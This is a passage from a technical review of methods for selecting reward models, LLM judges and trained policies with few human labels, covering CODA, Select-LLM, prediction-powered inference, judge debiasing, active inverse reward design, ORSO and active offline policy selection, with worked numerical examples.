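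CODA currently estimates a 58% probability that the person will prefer the first answer. The entropy is 0.830 bits now and would average 0.806 bits after the label, an expected gain of 0.024 bits. Labeling a pair where A and B agree would leave A's probability at 72% or 73%, so the disputed pair is the better choice.

With CODA's default settings, each label adds only 0.01 of a result to each candidate's table. In a two-class task, each table starts with at least eight imaginary results, so 100 labels add one more. CODA's early choices must therefore depend heavily on the consensus.

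### How the rules compare

Kay and colleagues replayed six rules on 26 classification tasks with more than 3,500 classifiers in total. The tasks included recognising animals in camera-trap photos, land use in satellite images, tumours in tissue samples and toxic comments online. Each task had between 9 and 240 candidate classifiers, and they ran each rule five times.

CODA had the lowest cumulative regret after 100 labels on 18 of the 26 tasks. It found a candidate within one point of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels on over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on over 80%. The table summarises the results for each task.

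| Rule | Tasks with lowest regret | Tasks where it beat random sampling | Median cumulative regret | Mean cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | – | 225 | 243 |
| Committee entropy | 3 | 12 | 224 | 267 |
| Active testing | 1 | 16 | 219 | 218 |
| VMA | 1 | 12 | 273 | 270 |
| Model Selector | 3 | 18 | 180 | 201 |
| CODA | 18 | 22 | 71 | 193 |

A median of 71 over 100 labels means CODA's choice was typically about 0.7 points short of the best candidate, compared with 2.3 points for random sampling. Results for several other rules varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little. Committee entropy was especially erratic. It had the lowest regret on three tasks, but on a task where classifiers trained on clip art were tested on sketches, its regret was 925, compared with 247 for random sampling.

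CODA has a large lead over Model Selector in the median but almost none in the mean, because one task, CoLA, accounts for 44% of CODA's total regret. On CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, CODA's cumulative regret was 2,227, 6.1 times that of random sampling. CODA also did badly on CivilComments, the toxic comments task, with 2.3 times the regret of random sampling.

Kay and colleagues attribute both failures to datasets in which one class is much more common than the other and candidates that favour one class. CODA's starting tables assumed more balanced classes than these datasets had. The best candidate on CivilComments was right on 98% of the common class and only 54% of the rare one, so CODA underrated it. On CoLA, CODA switched late in the run to a classifier that gives every sentence the same answer, and CODA's regret rose from 0.4 points after 50 labels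 to 56 points after 100. A developer using CODA on a real problem couldn't see this happening, because calculating regret requires the labels they haven't collected.

CODA's successes also depend less on human labels than a reader might infer from the headline figures. Twelve of the tasks use DomainNet, a collection of photos, paintings, clip art and sketches of the same kinds of object. On 11 of these, Kay and colleagues report the same regret, to one decimal place, before the first label and after 50. On the task that moved from sketches to photos, regret was 0.1 points both times, so the candidate chosen by consensus alone was already nearly as good as the best one. On the task that moved from photos to clip art, regret was 2.3 points at the start, after 50 labels and after 100. Labels mattered more on the camera-trap task, where regret fell from 6.1 points to 0.9 over the first 50.

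Kay and colleagues also tested CODA with individual components removed or replaced. Removing the consensus from the starting tables raised early regret significantly. Replacing information gain with committee entropy usually made results somewhat worse, but improved them on some tasks. How the method interprets labels seems to matter at least as much as how it chooses which examples to label.

### Candidates that write text

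*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind Model Selector from classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, to language models, which can write anything. A label is a reference answer, and a candidate's score is the similarity between its answer and the reference. The paper's method, Select-LLM, collects a reference for the question on which the candidates most likely to be best give the least similar answers.

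In a replay with 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the best competing method to find the best model reliably. On 17 of the datasets, the best competing method was a simple rule that labels the questions on which the candidates agree least and doesn't adapt to the labels it receives. On six datasets the simple rule led at first, for up to 16% of the full set of labels. In a pool of 500 questions, 16% is 80 labels, which may be all that a developer can collect.

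*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Online LLM Picker, which handles questions that arrive one at a time. It requests and weights labels much as Model Picker does. Since the correct answer could be any text, it treats each candidate's answer in turn as the reference and measures how widely the candidates' scores would vary. It then multiplies the largest of these variances by a measure of the remaining uncertainty about which candidate is best to get the probability of requesting the label.

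Turrin and colleagues tested Online LLM Picker on ten datasets, with between 5 and 54 language models per dataset and more than 130 in total. It needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best competing method to identify the best model in all 500 runs. The largest reduction was on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, where Online LLM Picker needed labels for 17% of the stream and the best competing method needed them for 60%. With 5,000 questions in the stream, this is 850 labels compared with 3,000.

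The method still needed many labels on most datasets, labelling between 13% and 84% of the stream. On a grammar correction task it saved almost no labels, labelling 74% of 2,000 items compared with 74.5% for the best rival. The leading models on that task were nearly tied. When the rules chose wrongly, the 95th percentile of the loss was only about 0.1%, so most of those labels went towards a choice that made little difference.

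The gold standard in this replay is similarity to a reference answer. On nine datasets, Turrin and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, so a good answer worded differently from the reference can score badly. On the tenth they used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them. The replay therefore shows that the method quickly finds the model whose answers most resemble the references, but people might prefer a different model.

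### Applying the results to reward models

No published replay appears to use reward models as the candidates and human preferences as the hidden labels. Durmazkeser and colleagues say their study doesn't cover human preferences or LLM judges. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) ranks reward models using the pairs on which they differ most, but it doesn't use hidden labels to test how many judgments different query rules need. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) uses a bandit to pick a reward model for each new preference pair, rather than choosing one model with a few human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses real human scores on 15 datasets, but it estimates the reliability of one LLM judge at a time.

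Such a replay would be fairly easy to run. The 16,038 human votes that Frick and colleagues collected could serve as the hidden labels, and each reward model could be run on those pairs to get its predictions. Until someone does this, any conclusion about reward models is inferred from other kinds of candidates.

One inference is that the choice of query rule should matter less for reward models, because a comparison between two answers has only two possible labels. Suppose candidates with total weight W prefer the first answer. Select-LLM's rule then picks the pair with the lowest W² + (1 − W)², which is the pair on which the weight is most evenly split. Committee entropy also picks the most even split, but it weights every candidate equally throughout. With right-or-wrong scoring, Select-LLM and Model Selector also update their weights in the same way, by multiplying the weight of each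 candidate that was right by a constant. The main decision left is how quickly to shift weight towards the candidates that have done well so far.

CODA would probably lose more than the others, because a two-class task has little class structure for it to use. Eight of its 26 tasks had two classes. CODA had the lowest regret on four of those eight and did worse than random sampling on three. Its median cumulative regret on the eight was 202, compared with 193 for Model Selector and 221 for random sampling. On the other 18 tasks, its median was 64, compared with 233 for random sampling.

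Two of those three bad results involved unbalanced classes, which a developer can avoid by showing each pair in random order, so that the first answer is the better one about half the time. A reward model that scores each answer separately gives the same scores in either order, so its error rate should be about the same in both classes. An LLM judge that always chose the first answer would be right only half the time, and nothing would lead CODA to favour it. But random order also makes the two rows of each confusion matrix nearly identical, so the matrix shows little beyond the candidate's overall accuracy.

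A developer could restore some structure to the two classes by always placing the longer answer first, so that they become "longer answer better" and "shorter answer better". A reward model biased towards longer answers would then do well on the first class and badly on the second. This might let CODA detect the bias from a few labels. It could also bring back the unbalanced classes that caused the failure on CoLA, and nobody seems to have tried it.

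Relying on the candidates' consensus is a greater worry. CODA's starting tables favor candidates that agree with the others, and Model Selector uses the majority's answers to set ε. Suppose four of five reward models score long answers higher even when they are worse, and the fifth does not. The consensus will share the bias, and CODA will initially rank the fifth model last. Labels on the disputed pairs would correct this, but a four-to-one split looks less informative than a more even one, so the method may request labels for other pairs first.

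Replays also treat each hidden label as correct, even though careful people often disagree about which answer is better. All of these replays score a candidate by its average performance over the pool. A reward model that is disastrously wrong on one pair in a thousand loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, so a method can select it and still count as having found a near-best candidate.

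## Experiments on measuring one proxy's error with few labels

A developer needs an interval around a proxy's estimated accuracy to reject it for missing a fixed standard, since a proxy that scores 70% on a small sample could have a true accuracy of 75%. Ranking proxies requires only the differences between them, which are easier to measure. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends comparing candidates on the same items, because noise that affects both cancels out.

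Proxies A and B from the earlier example are right on 72% and 69% of pairs and disagree on 10%. With 400 random human labels, the 95% interval on A's accuracy is about ±4.4 points. The same labels give an interval of ±3.1 points on the gap between A and B. If the developer tested each proxy on a separate set of 400 pairs, the interval on the gap would be ±6.3 points.

### Combining cheap labels with human ones

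An LLM judge can label a whole pool cheaply, but its bias doesn't average out. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a few human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. For each pair, let J be 1 if the judge prefers the answer that the proxy picked and 0 if not, and let H be the same for a person. If the judge alone labels N pairs, and both the judge and a person label n random pairs, the proxy's estimated accuracy is

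estimate = (average of J over the N pairs) + (average of H − J over the n pairs)

The judge's bias is added once and subtracted once, so the estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate's variance is Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n. The first term is small when the pool is large, and the second is small when the judge usually agrees with people.

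Suppose the judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the proxy's pick on 78% of them. A person and the judge then both label 200 other pairs, with these results:

| | Judge prefers the proxy's pick | Judge prefers the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the proxy's pick | 132 | 8 |
| Person prefers the other answer | 22 | 38 |

On these 200 pairs, the judge agrees with the proxy 154 times and the person agrees with it 140 times. The correction is therefore −14/200, or −7 points, which brings the estimate to 71%. Its 95% interval is ±5.3 points, compared with ±6.4 points from the human labels alone.

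A refinement gives the judge's labels less than full weight when they are noisy. The best weight here is 0.67, which moves the estimate to 70.7% and narrows the interval to ±5.0 points. A developer who requires 76% accuracy could then reject the proxy, because the upper end of the interval is 75.7%, compared with 76.4% using the human labels alone.

The judge has to be a different model from the proxy. A reward model always agrees with its own pick, so J would be 1 on every pair and the estimate would reduce to the human average.

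### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between H and J. If T is the total number of pairs, n human labels combined with the judge's labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

human labels on their own. In the example ρ² is 0.39, so the 200 human labels are worth about 326. In Arawjo's simulations, human labels went about 1.5 times as far when ρ² was 0.4 and 2.3 times as far when it was 0.6. Below 0.2 the judge added too little to justify using it. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels and sets 15 as the minimum. The developer must draw the labelled pairs at random and must not have used them to tune the judge, or the correction will understate the judge's errors.

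A judge can agree well with people and still miss a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, with simulated data, a set of style rules makes an AI system's written feedback shorter and improves it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge gives longer text higher scores, so its scores show no improvement (−0.08 points), even though its agreement with human scores on 15 items per version is high (0.83, where 1 is perfect). Correcting the judge's estimate with those same human scores gives an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

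In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method using random samples and right-or-wrong scores can cut the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under that condition, a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many pairs it labels.

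For reward models, the condition means that the judge is no better than the proxy at picking the answer people prefer. Suppose both are right on 90% of pairs. At best, the judge catches every mistake the proxy makes but wrongly faults the proxy on an equal number of other pairs. Even then, ρ² is only 0.44, and the human labels give the same precision as 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. So a judge saves the fewest labels on the most accurate proxies, including any specialised reward model that outperforms a general-purpose judge.

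If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the proxy, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. But a judge that often agrees with people may not reduce it at all. For example, if a proxy is right on 95% of pairs and a judge marks it wrong on a random 5%, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of pairs but provides no information about where the proxy is wrong.

Dorner and colleagues measured how much a judge model could at best reduce the number of labels needed on two language-model benchmarks, one with an answer key (MMLU) and one with expert human verdicts on chatbot answers (MT-Bench). With right-or-wrong scores, the reduction stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped somewhat, but the reduction was still less than a factor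 of two when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

A small sample of labels can also miss rare errors. If the judge and the proxy share a mistake on one pair in a thousand, 200 random labels will contain no example of it 82% of the time. When the judge and the person agree on every labelled pair, the correction is zero, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding a few artificial disagreements to the sample to guard against this.

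### Choosing which pairs people should label

A developer can also decide how often to pay for a human label, and on which pairs. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out the best policy for a cheap rater and an expensive one. Every pair gets a cheap label J, and with probability π it also gets an expensive label H. When it does, the method adds (H − J)/π to J. Dividing by π keeps the average unbiased, and is the same importance weighting that Model Picker uses.

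If π is the same for every pair, its best value is

π = √( (cost of J / cost of H) × D / (V − D) )

Here D is the share of pairs on which the two raters give different labels, and V is the variance of the expensive labels. If D is close to V or larger, the cheap rater doesn't help and the developer should buy an expensive label every time. In the running example, D is 0.15 and V is 0.21. If a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's label, the developer should send about 16% of pairs to people. Reaching a given precision then costs 81% as much as with human labels alone. With a judge that disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, it would cost 33% as much.

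The best active policy varies π from pair to pair. It makes π proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and always requests an expensive label when that error is above a threshold. This helps most when the judge is cheap, accurate on average and much less reliable on some pairs than on others. Suppose the judge in the example is wrong on 15% of pairs overall, but more often on the harder half of the pool. The formulas then give these costs, relative to human labels alone:

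| Judge's error rate, easier half | Judge's error rate, harder half | Best fixed rate | Best active policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 81% | 79% |
| 2% | 28% | 81% | 62% |

In the first row, the harder pairs carry twice the risk of error but need only 1.4 times as many human labels per pair, because the labeling rate scales with the square root of the risk. A fixed rate is therefore almost as good as the active policy. The active policy has a clear advantage only in the second row, and that advantage assumes the developer knows which pairs are hard.

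Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on real data. One task was to estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. The expensive rater was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, taking the majority of ten verdicts, and the cheap rater was a smaller model trained to predict those verdicts. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, the active policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would require. Because the expensive labels didn't come from humans, this result gives little evidence about savings in human labels.

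Another task did use human labels, which recorded whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source document. Both policies improved on human labels alone, but the active policy was only slightly better than the fixed rate. The cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little from item to item and poorly predicted its actual errors. A version of the active policy given the true errors often did much better. In all the experiments, the fixed rate improved substantially on buying only expensive labels.

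As in active testing, an error on a pair where one seemed unlikely gets a large weight, so bad uncertainty estimates can make active sampling worse than random sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, observed this when they used a poorly trained model to estimate a presidential candidate's approval from survey data. They mix the active sampling probabilities with a uniform rate, relying less on the active ones when the uncertainty estimates are poor. With enough data, the mixture is never worse than either active or uniform sampling alone. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, added a cheap labeller to active testing in a similar way and tested the method on tabular data and image classifiers.

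### Giving up unbiasedness

An unbiased estimate can still be far off when it rests on ten or twenty labels. Metric Match, the method of Unell and colleagues, drops the requirement of unbiasedness and tries to choose a representative set of items for people to label. It measures how well one LLM judge's scores correlate with human scores, using synthetic labels from other language models:

1. It calculates how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores over the whole pool.
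2. It draws 20 random subsets, each the size of the label budget, and calculates the same correlation in each.
3. It sends people the subset whose correlation is closest to the one for the whole pool, and reports the correlation between the judge and people on that subset.

In tests with real human scores and budgets of 5 to 50 labels, Metric Match reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection. It needed 32.5% fewer labels on average to reach the same error. Unell and colleagues estimated the largest saving at $1,041.67, on a medical dataset where Metric Match needed 25 labels instead of 50. They assumed that each label took five minutes and that experts were paid $500 an hour.

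Averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match had a lower error than random selection in 83.8% of the settings tested. A developer who uses the method once should expect a less reliable benefit. In individual trials, its error was lower only 53.8% of the time, and with 50 labels it was lower only about half the time.

The method assumes rank alignment, which means that the subsets that best reproduce the judge's correlation with other models also tend to best reproduce its correlation with people. Unell and colleagues prove that Metric Match beats random selection if this assumption holds, and they attribute the datasets where it did worse than random selection to failures of the assumption. A developer can't confirm the assumption in advance without human labels. It seems most doubtful when the models share a bias that people don't have, because a subset can then reflect how the models agree with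 the judge without reflecting how people do.

Unell and colleagues also tested decisions to accept or reject a judge, with required correlations of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. When only one of the two methods made the right decision in a trial, it was Metric Match 57% of the time. However, Metric Match gives a single number without an interval, so a developer who uses it to reject a judge doesn't know the chance of being wrong. It also doesn't choose the best of several judges.

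### Estimating a judge's bias from its own choices

Finding a judge's bias without any human labels would save even more human work. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a common attempt to do this, which adds a bias term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer's score becomes its quality plus a bonus c if the answer is elaborate, and the developer fits the qualities and c to the judge's choices.

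Suppose the judge picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 69% of the time. The two answers may be equally good, with the judge adding a bonus c of 0.8 for elaboration, or c may be zero and the elaborate answer may be better by 0.8. Both explanations predict the same choices. This holds for any number of answers, because lowering c and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. In 48 experiments with LLM judges, Xu and colleagues found that even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c.

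Fitting software returns a value for c anyway, because the usual method assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. The correction helps when this is roughly true and does harm otherwise. On a deliberately misleading part of LLMBar, a set of human-labelled pairs, a correction for length and formatting fitted using the human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On SummEval, where people tend to rate longer summaries higher, correcting for length without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

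The developer can measure a judge's bias towards whichever answer comes first without human labels. Showing the judge the same two answers in both orders changes their positions but not their quality, so comparing its choices is enough to measure the bias.

For other biases, Xu and colleagues propose a test that uses a few trusted labels, called anchors. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ones. The test checks whether the correction helps on those pairs, but doesn't measure the bias. With 5 anchors, it wrongly approved the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with 10 or more it never did. Because the trials reused 60 sets of answers, these results are still consistent with a false approval rate of up to 6%. The test missed many useful corrections, approving only 34% with 10 anchors and 59% with 40.

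The other solution is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer. The developer writes a terse version and an elaborate one with the same content and treats them as equal in quality, so the judge's choices between them measure c directly once the developer corrects for position bias. This needed no human labels and worked in every set of answers that Xu and colleagues built for four open judges. The added text must be worthless, which they ensured by adding clauses with no content. In ordinary answers, extra detail is often useful, so someone would first have to check that the two versions are equally good.

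## Experiments that try out the behaviour each reward produces

The checks described so far test a proxy on existing answers. Training on the proxy produces new answers, which may include the proxy's worst errors. In the earlier three-answer example, a random sample of 34 ordinary outputs misses the bad answer half the time, but best-of-100 sampling with the flawed proxy usually selects it. Several research groups therefore optimise each reward first and then judge the resulting behaviour. The drawback is that judging one policy gives no information about the others, a limitation known as bandit feedback.

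Most of these experiments come from simulated games and robotics, where training a policy takes little compute. All the experiments used a formula, an automatic task score or another language model in place of a human judge.

### Asking a designer to compare behaviours

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for an agent that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the agent buys a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent buys the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly bought one, so it makes that mistake when different flights are on sale.

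An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's finished reward only as evidence about which behaviour was best in training. That leaves her view of overnight flights unknown, because the best flight in training didn't depend on it. The active version (AIRD) asks her to compare behaviours that are not the best, in five steps:

1. **Planning.** The method draws a pool of candidate reward functions and works out in advance how an agent would behave under each one in the training environment.
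2. **Feature expectations.** It summarises each behaviour by the average total of every feature, such as dollars spent, stops and overnight flights. If the true reward is a set of weights on these features, the value of a behaviour is their weighted sum.
3. **The question.** It shows Alice a small set of candidates, and she picks the one whose behaviour she likes best.
4. **The Bayesian update.** It raises the probability of every possible true reward that makes her choice likely and lowers the probability of the rest.
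5. **The next question.** It looks for the set of candidates with the highest expected information gain and returns to step 3.

The update assumes that Alice usually picks the better behaviour but sometimes makes a mistake. If the true reward is r, the chance that she picks candidate w is proportional to

e^(β × value of w's behaviour under r)

For two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by β, which measures how reliable she is. Mindermann and colleagues set β to 0.5.

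Suppose one candidate leads to buying a $6 overnight flight and another to buying an $8 daytime flight, each with one stop. The method initially assigns equal probability to Alice not minding overnight flights and to her being willing to pay $3 to avoid one. If she doesn't mind them, the $6 flight is better by $2 and she picks the $8 flight 27% of the time. If she does mind, the $8 flight is better by $1 and she picks it 62% of the time. Picking the $8 flight therefore raises the probability that she dislikes overnight flights from 50% to 70%, while picking the $6 flight lowers it to 34%.

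Before Alice answers, the entropy of her choice is 0.99 bits, close to that of a coin toss. But 0.90 bits of this is noise that would remain even if we knew her preferences, so the expected information gain is only 0.09 bits. Subtracting the noise matters because Alice's answer is also hard to predict when she likes two behaviours equally, and in that case it provides almost no information.

Finding the best set of five candidates in a pool of 100 would mean checking about 75 million sets. The method starts with one random candidate and repeatedly adds the one that increases the information gain most, which takes about 400 checks. It also has a second kind of question for designers who find it hard to compare very different behaviours. In this one, Alice sets the weights of one to three features, perhaps with sliders, while the method fixes the others at values that make her answer informative.

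Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD in two small environments with 20 features each. One was a choice among 100 flights, and the other was a 10 × 10 grid where the agent should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. Most experiments started with a million possible true rewards. The researchers used AIRD to choose 20 questions about a single training environment. They then planned with the average of the rewards that were still plausible and measured regret in 100 new environments.

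The experiments compared choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random and with ordinary inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from the full set of candidates. Even with random questions, small sets led to lower regret than the full set after as few as five answers. The full set did better on the first question because it immediately identified the best behaviour in training, but repeating it gave little new information. Choosing questions by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and its advantage grew as fewer uncertainties remained. The quick greedy search did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets.

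In another experiment, the true reward also depended on hundreds of products of features, while the candidates shown to the designer were still simple weighted sums. AIRD did well when its list of possible true rewards included these products. When the list left them out, AIRD became confident about the reward but still had high regret in new environments. Similarly, if all of a developer's candidates ignore something people care about, each extra answer could make the developer more certain of the choice without improving it.

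A simulated designer, not a person, answered all of these questions. It chose answers at random using the same formula, with the same β, that the method used to interpret them, so the method had an exact measure of the designer's reliability. The simulation also assumed that people choose as accurately from a large set as from a small one, which Mindermann and colleagues call unrealistic. They leave tests with real designers to future work.

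Planning also takes far less computation in these environments than it would with language models. A pool of 100 candidates requires 100 planned behaviours before the first question, which is easy in a small grid but could mean 100 training runs for reward models.

### Caution about unfamiliar features

AIRD can't learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment. If a grid contains no lava, every possible penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour, so the designer's answers can't reveal the right one. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses this by asking about many environments and by making the agent avoid anything whose reward is still uncertain.

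The agent collects the environments it meets into batches. For each batch, the method picks one set of candidate rewards at a time, and the designer chooses the best candidate separately for each environment. The method updates its probabilities after every answer and carries them over to the next batch.

To be cautious, the planner samples plausible reward functions and scores each square of the grid under all of them. A familiar square might be worth 2 under every sampled reward, while a square with a new feature is worth 10, 6 or −7 depending on the sample. The new square has the higher average, 3, so an ordinary planner would enter it. One cautious planner scores the new square by its worst value, −7, and another by its average minus the variance, about −50, so both choose the familiar square.

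Liampas tested this on 12 × 12 grids, again with simulated answers. Ordinary AIRD came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments, the new method identified it after 30 answers when it asked five questions per batch, and after 15 when it asked one. With batches of ten environments, one question was enough, but the designer had to answer it ten times. Different environments seem to give more information than further questions about the same one.

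In another test, each new batch added features that earlier batches lacked. The agent needed about 40 answers to reach the best possible behaviour. While the agent was still very uncertain, the value of the cautious planner's routes varied about half as much across the plausible rewards as that of the ordinary planner's routes.

This caution has a drawback that Liampas calls "blindness to success". An agent that avoids uncertainty too strongly stays near its starting point and ignores its goal. In an extreme case, it might prefer a harmful action because it is certain of the result. A designer also can't save effort by giving one answer for a whole batch of environments. When Liampas tried that, the method never settled on a single reward, since a candidate may be the best in one environment and the worst in another.

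The protection also depends on representing the danger as a separate feature whose weight is still uncertain. A neural reward model gives an unfamiliar answer a single score, which doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar.

### Dividing training time between rewards

AIRD computes the behaviour each candidate produces before making any queries. When training takes a lot of compute, it makes more sense to train each policy briefly, then train the promising ones for longer. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) does this for robot control. Its candidates are shaping rewards, which give the agent frequent feedback during training, such as points for staying upright. The gold reward is the task reward, such as the distance a robot has run.

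ORSO treats each shaping reward as an arm of a bandit and gives it its own policy. In each round, it picks a reward, trains that reward's policy for one hundredth of a normal training run and measures the policy's task reward. Playing an arm changes it, unlike a slot machine, because the policy learns. A reward that looks poor after a few rounds may therefore lead to a good policy later, and an early leader may stop improving.

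Zhang and colleagues got the best results with a rule called D³RB, which tries to keep the regret of all the candidates in balance. It gives each candidate a coefficient d, an estimate of how quickly its regret builds up, and always trains the candidate with the lowest value of

d × √(number of rounds it has had)

All candidates start with the same d, so they take turns. After each round, the rule calculates an optimistic estimate of that candidate's average score by adding the shortfall that d allows and a margin for noise. If this is below a cautious estimate for some other candidate, the first candidate's d was too small and the rule doubles it. Because of the square root, a candidate whose d has doubled once gets a quarter as many rounds as one still at the starting d, and a candidate whose d has doubled twice gets a sixteenth as many.

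The guarantee requires one candidate to have the highest total score after any equal number of rounds, and its average score to keep rising. With high probability, the total regret of every candidate is then at most about six times the best candidate's regret, plus a noise term that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Poor candidates therefore can't use much more of the budget than the best one does. The assumption fails if a reward starts slowly and later overtakes the others, or if a proxy leads early and then suffers from overoptimisation. ORSO has some protection against such a decline in practice, because it checks the task reward after every round and keeps the best policy found so far.

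The experiments covered six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to turning an object in a robot hand. GPT-4 wrote the candidate rewards as code, in sets of 4, 8 or 16, and the total budget equalled 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With the largest budget, ORSO reached a task reward 56% higher than the usual approach, which trains every candidate for the same time. It matched rewards written by human experts in about the same time as the usual approach running on up to eight times as many graphics processors.

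One test on a four-legged robot had 96 candidate rewards and a budget of 15 training runs, so equal shares would have given each candidate less than a sixth of a run. Zhang and colleagues later trained a policy fully on each reward to check ORSO's choices. The rewards ORSO had picked across repeats of the test scored between 9.55 and 10.24, the highest score of any candidate. More than two dozen of the others scored below 5. Simpler bandit rules also beat equal shares in the main experiments, but with this many candidates the greedier ones often settled on a mediocre reward.

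All of this assumes that the developer can measure the task reward without human judgments. ORSO evaluates policies 100 times per full run, or 500 to 1,500 times over a budget of 5 to 15 runs. If a person had to give one yes-or-no verdict at each evaluation, that would take as many labels. This might be enough to guide the training, since the rule averages over many rounds, but not to pick the final policy, because hundreds of versions would have a perfect score of one out of one. Measuring a success rate to within about ten points takes 100 verdicts. Doing so at every evaluation would take 50,000 to 150,000 labels and cost at least as many dollars at Lambert's prices. Evaluating ten times per run would reduce this to between 5,000 and 15,000 labels, which is comparable to the 12,190 votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

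Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some goals, such as a "nice" walking style, have no simple task reward. They suggest learning one from human preferences or using a vision-language model as the evaluator. Either would be another proxy, and the developer would have to decide whether to trust it.

### Testing policies that already exist

A developer who has already trained the policies only has to decide which ones to test. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for policies trained entirely on logs of past behaviour. Its candidate policies differ in training algorithm and settings, not in reward, but the method would apply equally to policies trained on different proxies. The method uses two sources of information to reduce the number of live trials.

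One source is the logs, which off-policy evaluation uses to predict how well each policy would do. The method treats this prediction as a noisy trial. For instance, if the prediction has a standard error of 0.2 and the score of a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.4, the prediction counts as much as four trials. A policy with a predicted score of 0.6 that averages 0.2 over its first four trials then has a combined estimate of 0.4, before the method takes similar policies into account.

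The other source is similarity between policies. The method compares the actions that two policies would take in the same recorded situations and computes their average distance d. It then assumes that the correlation between the policies' values is

e^(−d/l)

where l is a scale that the method fits to the data. Two policies at a distance of l/10 have a correlation of 0.90, so a trial of one says a good deal about the other. At a distance of 3l the correlation is only 0.05. To choose the next trial, the method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each policy's estimated value and tests the policy with the highest total.

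Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks with 50 or 200 candidate policies each. The offline predictions alone led to better choices than spreading up to a few hundred live trials evenly over the policies. Combining the predictions with live trials soon beat both approaches. On the simulated robot-arm tasks, the combination reduced the regret of the offline choice by more than half within 100 trials. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference, because the extra policies were similar to those already in the set.

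Removing any component made the results worse, and sharing evidence between similar policies helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some offline prediction methods made large errors and produced rankings that correlated negatively with the true ones. With a budget of 50 trials, ignoring such predictions could give better results than using them.

The method also worked on a physical robot arm that stacked objects. It chose among 20 policies at a time, and each test consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects. After fewer than 200 tests, the method's regret was lower than that of the offline predictions, which were already very good for these policies. The results varied a lot between runs, however. Konyushkova and colleagues then used the model to predict which of 69 saved versions of the best policy would do well. All five they tried were 1.6% to 5% better than the version they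 had been using. A developer could use the same approach to choose when to stop training on a proxy, before overoptimisation sets in.

Of the designs in this section, this one looks the most practical with human judges, because 100 or 200 trials need only 100 or 200 judgments if one verdict is enough for each trial. However, it is likely to miss rare errors. If two policies act identically in 999 of 1,000 situations but one does something disastrous in the last, the average distance between them is tiny, so the method would count the safe policy's successful trials as evidence in favour of the dangerous one.

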